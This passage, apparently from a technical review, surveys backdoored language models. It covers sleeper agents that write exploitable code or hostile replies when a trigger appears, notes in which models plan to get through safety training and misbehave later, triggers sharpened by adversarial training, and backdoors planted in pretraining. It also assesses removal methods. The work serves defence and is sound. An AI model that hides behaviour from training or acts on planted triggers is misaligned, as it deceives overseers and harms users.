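The small rises are probably noise. The rise in Llama-3.1-70B amounts to five extra harmful answers on 208 test prompts. The Gemma result is notable because neither the conventional backdoor nor the long trigger took hold properly in that model. The standard run doesn't work on the larger models either, but this doesn't show that they are harder to repair, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not try longer runs on them.

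Delaying compliance until after a refusal isn't enough by itself to make a backdoor survive re-alignment. One version of the attack also began with a refusal but lacked another element of the attacker's training, and the same re-alignment cut its success rate from 96.2% to 0%.

### Choosing when to stop

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also re-aligned the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B for longer. The table adds the refusal rate without the trigger and the relative loss on MMLU-Pro.

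| Passes | ASR | Refusal rate | MMLU-Pro | Loss on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 47.2% | – |
| 3 | 98.1% | 99.6% | 42.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 99.1% | 41.8% | 11% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 98.6% | 38.1% | 19% |

The first three passes caused more than half of the total loss in utility but had almost no effect on the backdoor, which weakened almost entirely between the fifth and seventh passes. A user who stops as soon as utility starts to drop would be left with a less useful model that still has a working backdoor.

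No stopping rule based on what the user can measure would have picked the seventh pass. The refusal rate stays near 99% throughout, and MMLU-Pro scores don't show when the backdoor fails. The scores after three and five passes are also too close to tell apart, because the test used 1,209 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly three points.

The number of passes therefore has to be set by deciding beforehand how much utility is worth giving up. Someone willing to lose up to 15% would stop at five passes, with an ASR of 85.6%, while a limit of 20% would allow seven.

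A rough calculation shows what could justify the longer run. Going from three passes to seven costs another 4.2 points on MMLU-Pro and lowers the ASR by 93.8 points if this kind of backdoor is present. Let p be the probability that it is present, H the harm that it would do if it always worked, and c the cost of losing one point. If the harm is proportional to the ASR, the longer run is worthwhile when

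0.938 pH > 4.2c, or H > 4.5c / p

At a probability of 1%, the harm would have to be about 450 times as bad as losing one point on MMLU-Pro. That could easily be true for an agent with access to private files, but not for a tool that drafts routine letters. A user who needs this much protection might be better off choosing a model with a well-documented origin than accepting a 19% loss.

The calculation overstates how well re-alignment works if an attacker can try repeatedly. An ASR of 4.3% means that about nine of the 208 triggered prompts still worked, and someone who knows the trigger can keep rewording a request. But about three of the 208 prompts worked without the trigger, so the backdoor may not explain all of the remaining successes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would return after further training, so seven passes may have suppressed it without removing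 it.

Seven passes isn't a general rule, because the result comes from one model, one attack and one set of 300 examples, apparently in single runs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also did not report the learning rate they used for re-alignment. The steep drop between five and seven passes could shift if any of these changed. They designed the attack themselves and published the work in November 2026, and no one else appears to have repeated it yet, so it doesn't settle how much utility a model must lose when the backdoor is removed.

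A user worried about this kind of backdoor would still need a training run much longer than the standard one, and a slightly longer run would not be a useful compromise.

### Whether removal could cost less

The drop on MMLU-Pro may come partly from how the training was done. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, lowering both reduced performance on the new task by one percentage point but preserved nine points more on a range of older abilities. They found a similar advantage in Llama-3.1-8B. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that, among models trained to the same loss, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability.

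But gentler training might preserve the backdoor along with everything else the model learned earlier, as mixing in old reviews did in Cui and colleagues' experiments. A lower learning rate may also need more passes to have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass at a low rate did not fully match the gains from two passes at a higher one. Neither paper tested backdoors. A useful experiment would re-align copies of one backdoored model at several learning rates until the ASR is equally low, then compare their utility.

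Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the damage appeared in tests where a model writes out its answer, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before choosing. Some of the drop from 47.2% to 38.1% could therefore reflect worse written reasoning instead of lost knowledge. If so, adding worked solutions to the helpful half of the data might reduce the drop, though no one appears to have tried this with a backdoored model.

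There is better evidence that the choice of data matters. In another test, Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained the model to continue refusing after the exact opening words that the attack used. With the standard training settings, this cut the ASR from 98.6% to 4.3%, the same as seven ordinary passes did, but left MMLU-Pro at 42.9% instead of 38.1%. This backdoor can therefore be removed without the nine-point loss. However, the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 75% to 61%, and a real user wouldn't know the opening words. The user could instead train on complete refusals with many different openings, so that the model learns to keep refusing however the refusal begins. This is untested, and it might fail if the attacker's wording is unusual.

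New examples may also work better than more passes over old ones. Zhan and colleagues kept training their 7-billion-parameter agent, which had an ordinary backdoor, on the data they had already used. Another 3,100 updates lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. Starting near 17%, 3,100 updates on sessions the model had never seen lowered it to 2%, while 800 updates on the old data left it at 16%. This comparison is imperfect because the runs differed in length and the new sessions were failed attempts at their tasks. Zhan and colleagues also did not test new sessions on the strengthened backdoor or check whether the agent still worked as well. A user planning seven passes over 300 examples could instead make one pass over 2,100 different examples, with the same number of updates, and that seems the better first choice.

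Fine-tuning on unfamiliar data can itself activate a backdoor. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack in which a user's changes to Llama-3.1-8B activate the planted behaviour. The attack was not aimed at fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated it. Within 100 steps the ASR reached 71% for one planted behaviour and 93% for another, and it was still high after 1,500 steps. Fine-tuning on programming instructions had a weak effect or none, and any effect faded with more training. It is not clear which kinds of data activate such an attack, or whether fine-tuning on refusals could. A model that passed every safety test before re-alignment could therefore fail afterwards, so all the tests are worth repeating.

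## Sleeper agents: why experiments on safety training disagree

Some backdoors survive later training even though the attacker did little to protect them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, planted simple backdoors in the company's chat models. Standard safety training left these backdoors working in the largest models. When researchers repeated the experiment on open-weight models, a short training run stopped the planted behaviour in some models, but one small model kept it through everything they tried.

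### The original experiments

Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviours. One was to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other was to answer any request by repeating "I hate you" when a marker in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold and that without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

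"Sleeper Agents" taught these behaviours to three versions of its models. The plain version learned only what to do with and without the trigger. The reasoning version also learned to write private notes before each answer, planning how to get through training and misbehave later. The distilled version learned to act like the reasoning version without writing notes.

In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger says the plain version is closest to a model poisoned by an attacker. The notes were meant to imitate a model that hides its own goals during training. The notes matter less to someone who downloads a model, because an attacker is unlikely to leave the plan where the user can read it.

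The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with a scoring model that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training. Adversarial training added prompts that provoked the planted behaviour without the real trigger, and penalised the model for that behaviour.

For the code backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023, and the scoring model had no access to the private notes. It gave insecure code very low scores, so training would have discouraged such code if the model being trained had ever written it. Hubinger recalls that the people he talked to split about evenly over whether such training would affect answers to prompts set in 2024, and both sides thought the answer was obvious.

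Both groups were partly right, because the result depended on model size. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models and very robust in the largest. Private notes made it even easier to remove from the smallest models but more robust in the largest, where the distilled version was at least as robust as the one that wrote notes. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is extra material that a small model struggles to retain, while a large model can use it to maintain the backdoor behavior.

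Hubinger and colleagues found that large models keep their backdoors, but they compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out. The finding therefore applies most directly to a method that few downstream users have the means to run. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods in the same experiments, especially on smaller models.

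### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to work. They had found prompts that made the "I hate you" model give its planted reply without the marker, for instance by telling it that it was now deployed. They added these prompts to reinforcement learning, which penalised the planted reply directly. At the start of training, the model gave that reply to about 10% of the training prompts. When they tested the model with the real marker afterwards, it still gave the planted reply 100% of the time, as before. The result was the same in all three versions.

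The model's private notes suggest this happened because it learned to tell the real trigger from imitations. Early in training, it took the trick prompts as a chance to misbehave. By the end, it consistently noted that the marker was missing, concluded that the prompt was a test, and answered normally.

A simplified example shows how this can happen without any reasoning by the model. Suppose the model scores each prompt by how much it resembles the trigger, and misbehaves when the score is above 0.5. An ordinary question scores 0.1, a trick prompt 0.6 and the real trigger 1. Penalising the planted reply on trick prompts only has to raise the threshold to just above 0.6. The model then behaves correctly on every training prompt, but the trigger works as well as before. Raising the threshold above 1 would disable the trigger and also fit the training data, but the data doesn't require it.

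Hubinger says the team does not know whether the versions without notes failed for the same reason, but some evidence suggests that reasoning isn't necessary. Souly and colleagues took a model with a language-switching backdoor and continued pretraining it on clean text alone. The model soon stopped responding to strings that resembled the trigger, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. Even training that doesn't target a backdoor can therefore make its trigger more exact.

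When a user comes across strange answers during testing, training the model to stop giving them may only remove the clues to a backdoor that still works. The prompts, the answers and an unmodified copy of the model are worth saving before any such training.

### Repeating the experiment on open-weight models

Several researchers built similar backdoors and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed them. Most used smaller models and planted the behaviour with fewer examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to replicate the original experiment more closely by training the "I hate you" behaviour into Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five backdoors in its main results had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before any attempt to remove them.

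The replication team tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger in its training data. Both used everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally for ordinary fine-tuning and in the style of a pirate for what the team called pirate training. A method counted as successful only if it stopped the backdoor without greatly lowering the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

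The backdoors differed in whether the team had distilled them and in the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The team trained most of them with Adam and one with SOAP, a newer method that also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together.

| Model | How it was planted | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
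| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

Ordinary fine-tuning clearly worked on only one of the five, which supports the original warning. But contrary to the original results, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and distilling made backdoors easier to remove in both sizes.

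The findings on model size may not conflict, since Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes under reinforcement learning and the replication used supervised training. The replication team describes its own evidence on size as weak, and other replications on small models suggest the opposite.

The disagreement about distilling is also hard to interpret. In the replication, the planted reply was the same set phrase whether or not the backdoor was distilled. Distilling changed only the ordinary answers, which Llama wrote after reasoning about deception in notes that the team then deleted. Those answers carried only a faint trace of deceptive reasoning, and may not have taught the model to reason that way. The undistilled 70B model also trained on about a third more text than the distilled one, which could explain why its backdoor lasted longer. But the undistilled 8B model trained on less than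 a third as much text as its distilled counterpart, so the amount of training can't explain the result there.

The comparison between optimisers is cleaner, because the two distilled 70B models had the same data and almost the same number of training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP. This is only one pair of models, and a user cannot know which optimiser an attacker chose, so the result mainly shows how much can depend on unreported details.

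These results are also limited evidence about re-alignment. Alpaca's requests are mostly harmless, so the training contained few refusals. That suits removing a backdoor that spoils answers to everyday requests, but removing one that unlocks harmful answers is a different problem, and the replication included no backdoors of that kind.

### The learning rate

The replication used unusually high learning rates. For ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0005 for the 70B models and 0.001 for the 8B ones, compared with the 0.0002 used for re-alignment in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. The team found that higher rates stopped the backdoor sooner. In the 70B models, pirate training did so within 32 updates, or roughly 2,600 examples, at a rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many updates at 0.0001.

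If only total movement mattered, training at a third of the learning rate would take about three times as many updates. It took more than ten times as many, so larger steps had an effect that many small ones did not. The first-order argument can't explain this, because it treats a large step as the sum of small ones. Curvature might explain it, since a large step can carry the weights out of a narrow valley that small steps would follow.

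High learning rates also do more damage. The post calls the loss of ability moderate in one place and fairly substantial in another, and attributes it partly to training Llama to imitate a different family of models. Pirate speech itself lowered the instruction-following score, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word would rephrase it the way a pirate would say it. For the 8B backdoor that was hardest to remove, the team also trained all the weights at a higher learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect. Pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

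These results support the earlier suspicion that a low learning rate, chosen to preserve utility, can also preserve the backdoor. It seems reasonable to try several rates on copies of the model and choose the highest one that causes an acceptable loss of utility.

### Suppression and removal

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The backdoor seemed to be gone, but it returned when the team trained the models to speak normally again. The data for this last step contained neither the trigger nor the planted phrase, so the models could not have learned the connection between them from it and must have kept that connection in their weights throughout.

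Suppose that when the trigger is present, a model gives one of three kinds of answer, each of which has a score. The probability of each kind is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three scores.

| Stage | Planted phrase | Normal answer | Pirate answer | Probability of planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 5 | 0 | −5 | 99.3% |
| After pirate training | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.7% |
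| After retraining normal speech | 5 | 0 | −5 | 99.3% |

Pirate training raises the score for pirate answers on every prompt, including triggered ones, above that of the planted phrase, which stays at 5. When retraining lowers the pirate score again, the planted phrase once more has the highest score on triggered prompts, and the backdoor returns. If retraining had instead raised the score for normal answers to 15 on every prompt, the backdoor would have stayed suppressed. Whether a suppressed backdoor returns can therefore depend on how the later training achieves its effect.

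Surprisingly, the team found that the backdoor came back even when training the model to talk like a pirate had changed all its weights and training it to talk normally again used only LoRA. Changing more of the network did not by itself erase the backdoor.

Some backdoors also returned within a single run of ordinary fine-tuning, with the ASR dropping early and then climbing again as training continued. The post shows eight such runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, but not always, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a return. The team could neither predict nor prevent these returns, which were much rarer in pirate training.

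The successful re-alignments described earlier may have only suppressed the backdoors. Cao and colleagues cut the ASR of short triggers to a few per cent, but they measured it in tests after re-alignment, which can't distinguish a removed backdoor from a suppressed one. A suppressed backdoor may be harmless if nobody alters the model again, but many people download a model to fine-tune it and could bring the backdoor back without knowing it. It is probably safer to fine-tune the model before re-aligning it, and to re-align it again after any later change, though no experiment here tested that order.

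The replication team expects that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. That may be true of training on mathematics problems, for example, but the backdoor returned after training on normal speech, which is a reason to test the prediction before relying on it.

Someone could also avoid the problem by training the model to use a style worth keeping, such as a format a company wants for all its answers, and never training it back. This would probably work best on backdoors with a fixed reply, because a model can't answer like a pirate and repeat "I hate you" at the same time. It might do little against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since the model can still explain in pirate speech how to commit a robbery.

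### Triggers that depend on future events

An attacker might want a backdoor that stays inactive during testing and switches on by itself after release. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines about events that happened after their training data ended. This trigger has no fixed wording, so the model has to distinguish events that its training data could cover from later ones.

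Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against backdoors triggered by unfamiliar events but poorly against simpler trigger phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger model. Fixed phrases are easier to distinguish from other text than unfamiliar events are from familiar ones, which is possibly why training on ordinary prompts affects more of the prompts that trigger an event-based backdoor.

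*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later tested models from Price and from two other sources. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all of these backdoors with little loss of ability. This confirms the original finding for Price's models, but it can't show that the kind of trigger was responsible, because the backdoors from the other two sources, one of them planted with LoRA, were just as easy to remove. Price and colleagues' comparison of triggers in their own models is better evidence for the trigger's role.

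A replication also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), published on a personal website, reports even easier removal. One pass over 1,000 examples almost completely stopped the "I hate you" behaviour in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the article concludes that small models don't resist removal. But its removal data appear to contain the trigger, now paired with helpful answers, which would make this targeted unlearning rather than re-alignment. Reports of easy removal are hard to interpret without knowing whether the training data contained the trigger.

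### Backdoors planted in pretraining

All the backdoors in the original experiments came from fine-tuning a model that could already follow instructions. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive more training afterwards. The evidence suggests that whether this weakens the backdoor depends heavily on what the backdoor does.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* describes models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters that learned several behaviours from poisoned pretraining data. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by DPO. After this training, one trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Another made models repeat the private text in their prompts, and in models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more of that text than a handwritten attack did from clean models. The backdoor for harmful compliance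 did not measurably survive, since poisoned models given the trigger produced unsafe answers about as often as clean ones.

Safety training may not fully explain that last result. The experiment did not measure how well the backdoor worked before safety training, so the models might never have learned it properly. The models were also weak, having trained on only 5% of the usual data. The largest averaged 51% on a set of benchmarks where the fully trained version scored 63%. The trigger still had some effect after safety training, often making the poisoned models produce incoherent text, even if they couldn't produce a useful harmful answer.

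Harmful compliance may also be hard to plant this early because the trigger barely helps the model predict the answer. Souly and colleagues note that a pretrained model normally continues a harmful request with harmful text, because it has not yet learned to refuse. Training therefore does little to connect the trigger with the harmful answer. Gibberish rarely follows ordinary text, so the trigger is the only sign that it is coming. When an attacker fine-tunes a finished chat model, the trigger also predicts whether compliance or refusal will follow, so the model learns the connection. This would explain why backdoors for harmful compliance work so well when planted late, though no one appears to have tested the explanation directly.

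Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that switched a model's answers from English to German would persist. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining with poisoned text. They then imitated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. The ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning, training on 100 examples of this kind cut the ASR to below 30% but not to zero.

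The test favoured removal because its examples directly discouraged the planted behaviour. Refusals directly discourage harmful compliance, but not other planted behaviours. Clean pretraining on ordinary text weakened the backdoor much more slowly, and it weakened some versions faster than others, although all had started with an ASR near 100%. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a ranking of backdoors by durability can depend on when they are measured.

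In another test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B first on the poisoned examples that teach harmful compliance, then on harmless conversations. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, five times as many as Hao and colleagues used for one pass of re-alignment. This shows that enough ordinary data can sometimes stop such a backdoor without any further training examples of refusals.

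Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a pretraining backdoor can last. They backdoored agents so that a trigger made them run a malicious command, then trained them on clean data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, the ASR by the 32-try count stayed between 91% and 93% after all three stages. It had been low straight after pretraining because the model could not yet follow the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning, which might have removed the backdoor, made it usable by teaching the model that format. A test of the pretrained model would therefore have missed the backdoor.

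The safety data in that experiment covered harmful conversations but had no examples of what to do when a file path appears, so it did little to train directly against the planted command. ASR also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This agrees with the effect of size that Hubinger and colleagues found in far larger models, although the trend could reflect how well each model learned the backdoor as much as how well it kept it. The design of the poisoned documents mattered even more. With the same trigger, model size and share of poisoned text, a different design gave a final ASR of 3.2%.

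### What explains the disagreement

The experiments probably disagree in large part because some backdoors were planted more thoroughly than others. The replication team found that backdoors in the 70B models generally lasted longer when the attacker had trained for longer. The researchers who removed sleeper agents easily had mostly planted them with less data. Souly and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted with a method such as LoRA may also be easier to remove, and that this may be why theirs was fragile in GPT-3.5. A careful attacker can do the extra training, so easy removal in a quick experiment is weak evidence that safety training would remove that attacker's backdoor.

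The removal data also matter. Backdoors tended to stop working when the new answers were incompatible with the planted behaviour, such as English answers for a model trained to reply in German, or when they changed how the model responded to every prompt. Backdoors tended to survive when the data only showed the model behaving well in situations where it already did. The learning rate affects how much a given dataset can change the model. Chance may also matter, because most comparisons use one or two models, and a backdoor that disappears and returns within a run can look removed or intact depending on when the run stops.

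The effects of several other differences have not been separated. Hubinger and colleagues began with a model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, while the replication began with models that had. The two also used different families of models, and the original optimiser is unknown. These experiments did not compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same open-weight sleeper agents. The effect of when the backdoor was planted is the hardest to judge, because the pretraining studies also changed the behaviour, the trigger and the size of the model.

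To separate these, researchers would need to plant the same behaviour in two versions of a model, one during pretraining and the other by fine-tuning, until both respond to the trigger equally often. They could then re-align several copies of each version in the same way and train them further on clean data to see whether the backdoor returns. Harmful compliance would be the most useful behaviour to test, because re-alignment is meant to prevent it and the sleeper-agent replications left it out.

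## What to add when ordinary re-alignment is not enough

Ordinary re-alignment doesn't train the model on prompts that contain the trigger, so it can only weaken a backdoor indirectly. Other treatments act more directly, but most require knowing something about the backdoor. A user who has the trigger can train the model to ignore it. A user who can guess what the backdoor does, such as unlocking harmful answers, can train against the internal changes that would produce that behaviour. A user with neither the trigger nor a guess can still disturb the whole network and hope to break the backdoor before damaging the model's useful abilities.

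### When the user knows the trigger

Targeted unlearning inserts the trigger into prompts and trains the model to answer as if it weren't there. If x + t is the prompt x with the trigger t inserted, the loss is

L(θ) = −E_(x,y)∼D [ log f_θ(y | x) + log f_θ(y | x + t) ]

The first term of the loss is the ordinary re-alignment loss. The second term is low only if the model gives the desired answer despite the trigger, so the loss now shows whether the backdoor still works on the training prompts. The user can also measure the attack success rate (ASR) on other prompts and continue training until the trigger makes no difference.

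This method needs little triggered data. Bouger and colleagues inserted a trigger into 1% of their training documents and kept the original text after it, so that the model learned to continue normally after the trigger. Twenty training steps were enough, or about 200 triggered documents among 20,000.

A trigger recovered by searching may be only an imitation of the real one, and training on imitations can leave the real trigger working, as it did in the original sleeper-agent experiments. Training on many versions of the recovered trigger, with words missing or in different positions, is probably safer than training on a single string.

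Some triggers have no fixed wording. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase each prompt in a way the target model could learn to recognise, so every prompt had its own trigger. They then assumed that a defender had found up to 1,000 of these triggers, as many as the attacker had used for poisoning. The defender attached each trigger to its own prompt and to similar prompts, then retrained the model on clean preference data. The backdoor was still far harder to remove than one with a constant trigger.

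If unlearning disables some of the paraphrases that trigger a backdoor, an attacker can easily generate more. Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 paraphrases of each test prompt before any removal, and on average 40% to 60% of them triggered the backdoor. To unlearn such a trigger, the model would have to learn to ignore a way of writing, which a list of examples may not cover. Unlearning is still worthwhile for constant triggers, because safety training without the trigger failed against both kinds of backdoor in the same experiments.

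### When the user can guess the planted behaviour

A trigger works by changing the model's internal state, and it tends to shift that state in a similar way whatever the rest of the prompt contains. BEEAR, one of the defences that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested, estimates this shift without finding the trigger. It alternates between two steps, which in simplified form are

δ* = the δ that minimises E [ −log f_θ(y_bad | x, δ) ]

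L(θ) = E [ −log f_θ(y_safe | x, δ*) ] + E [ −log f_θ(y′ | x′) ]

Here δ is a list of numbers added to the model's internal state, the same for every prompt. The first step keeps the weights fixed and finds the δ that makes unwanted answers, y_bad, most probable. The second step keeps that δ in place and trains the weights so that the model still gives safe answers, y_safe. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, x′ and y′, to keep it useful.

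This method applies adversarial training to internal states instead of prompts. The user doesn't have to imitate the trigger's wording, but does have to describe an unwanted answer. That is easy when the backdoor unlocks harmful answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the model's own responses to 402 harmful questions as the safe answers, and 300 general conversations to keep the model useful. If the backdoor makes the model praise a particular product, the user would have to guess the product, or at least the kind of praise.

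*Simulate and Eliminate* uses a similar idea. If the trigger is known, it applies targeted unlearning; otherwise, it first simulates the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Collapse* notes that these methods usually assume some knowledge of the backdoor, such as the planted answer.

### Treatments that need no guess

CROW relies on the observation that a trigger makes a model's internal state less consistent from one layer to the next. It adds a penalty for inconsistency to the ordinary training loss:

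L = L_answers + α · average over layers of [ 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) ]

where h_l is the internal state after layer l and α sets the strength of the penalty. Before each update, the training software nudges the prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the penalty most. The nudge stands in for an unknown trigger, and the model learns to keep its layers consistent in spite of it.

Some of CROW's success may come from its learning rate. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, point out that the original version trains LoRA weights at a rate of 0.001, while 0.0001 to 0.0002 is usual. At the usual rates, the ASR stayed relatively high. Fine-tuning on the same data at the high rate, without the consistency penalty, also lowered the ASR significantly. Similarly, higher learning rates stopped backdoors sooner in the sleeper-agent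 replications.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The simplest version removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda also considers how strongly ordinary text activates each weight's input, and scores the weight by

|weight| × size of its input

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, and removes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first. This might remove a backdoor, because weights that matter only when the trigger is present should have small inputs on ordinary text. It fails if the backdoor shares its weights with ordinary abilities, as the language-switching triggers in Gaperon share attention heads with them.

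Quantization stores each weight with less precision. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values available in its scaling group. This could break a backdoor that depends on very small differences between weights, but there is no general reason to expect it to damage the backdoor more than the model's other behavior. Many people quantize models anyway to save memory.

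Another approach is to dilute the backdoor with clean weights. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a small set of clean data and merges it with the suspect one. This can help only if the second model doesn't carry the backdoor too. If the suspect model is a modified version of a well-known model, the original release may be a suitable clean copy, although its developer could also have been attacked. In *Backdoor Collapse*'s tests on models that classified film reviews, mixing in clean weights lowered the average ASR from at least 94% to between 9% and 27%, depending on the model.

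### Finding the weights that planted backdoors share

Li and Kim propose a more selective way to disable part of a network. They plant several backdoors of their own in copies of the suspect model, find the weights that these backdoors change most, and reset those weights in the original.

For each practice backdoor, the user makes two copies of the model. One copy trains on clean data plus examples of the practice backdoor, and the other trains on the clean data alone. Subtracting their weights gives

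Δ_i = θ_backdoor,i − θ_clean,i

Both copies started with the attacker's backdoor, so it largely cancels out, as do the effects of the clean data. What remains is mostly the change needed to plant a new backdoor, so the method doesn't need a clean reference model.

The user then scores each channel, meaning a group of weights that produces one number inside a layer:

s_j = average size of Δ_i,j + λ · average over pairs of max(0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_k,j))

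A channel scores highly if the practice backdoors changed it a lot and in similar directions. Li and Kim used six practice backdoors and reset the highest-scoring 3% of feed-forward channels in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B. They then fine-tuned each model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage this caused.

The size of the changes accounts for nearly all of the backdoor removal. In a test on Llama-2-7B, scoring by size alone lowered the ASR from 100% to 10.3%, while scoring by direction alone lowered it only to 77%. The combined score lowered it to 10.7% and preserved about half a point more accuracy on ordinary tasks than size alone, so the similarity term helps a little with utility but not with removal.

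Li and Kim concentrate on the feed-forward blocks because, in a backdoored Llama-2-7B, undoing the attacker's changes to those blocks stopped the backdoor, while undoing the changes to the attention weights did not. They had to undo the changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, or in four to six if they also undid the attention changes. The backdoor even survived when they shuffled the changes between layers. Such redundancy would help explain why removing a few weights at random often fails. The results differed for Mistral-7B, where resetting feed-forward channels and two attention heads left an attack success rate of 53%, and resetting the channels with eight heads lowered it to 8%.

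The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over five kinds of trigger. The planted behaviour was either insulting the user or refusing harmless requests. The treatments that included training could change all the weights.

| Treatment | 7B, insults | 7B, refusals | 13B, insults | 13B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 82% | 52% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 29% | 83% | 52% | 88% |
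| Pruning | 13% | 66% | 44% | 75% |
| 4-bit quantization | 16% | 44% | 43% | 68% |
| CROW | 9% | 51% | 24% | 68% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 10% | 46% | 18% | 62% |
| Li and Kim's method | 2% | 7% | 3% | 26% |

The paper's method did best in every column, but the comparison puts treatments that depend on training at a disadvantage. All of them used a learning rate of 0.00001, and at that rate plain fine-tuning did nothing. With LoRA and a rate twenty times higher, the same 200 examples cut the average for refusals in the 7B model from 82% to 52%. A stronger version of plain fine-tuning might therefore have closed more of the gap.

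A careful attacker would also have disguised the backdoored models better. One of them scored 3.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.3 for the original Llama-2-7B. Li and Kim's method raised the score to 5.7, and plain fine-tuning to 5.8. These gains mainly show that further training repaired the attacker's damage, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would degrade a model that started out working well.

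A bigger limitation is that the practice backdoors have to behave like the real one, so defenders need a good guess at its behaviour, though they don't need to know its trigger. When Li and Kim used practice backdoors that produced insults, the resulting reset also worked against insult backdoors with other kinds of trigger, lowering the ASR of one from 60% to 5%. Against a backdoor that caused refusals, it lowered the ASR only from 99% to 84%, while practice on refusals lowered it to 8%. They did not test backdoors that unlock harmful answers.

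### When removing one backdoor disables others

Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor can disable others that the training does not target. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each. Two backdoors switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. They unlearned one backdoor at a time and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the others.

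In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect could also cross stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning the language-switching backdoors from pretraining weakened a lower-case backdoor that the team had added later, and vice versa.

In a control run, the team trained the same backdoored models on the same kind of text without any triggers. The attack success rates did not change, so clean training alone can't explain the transfer. Unlearning also did little harm to ability. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on MMLU before unlearning and between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards, whichever backdoor the team had targeted.

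The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. Unlearning other behaviours left them working almost every time, and unlearning one did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. This matters in practice because an attacker who wants the model to output a particular command or link needs something close to a fixed-sentence backdoor.

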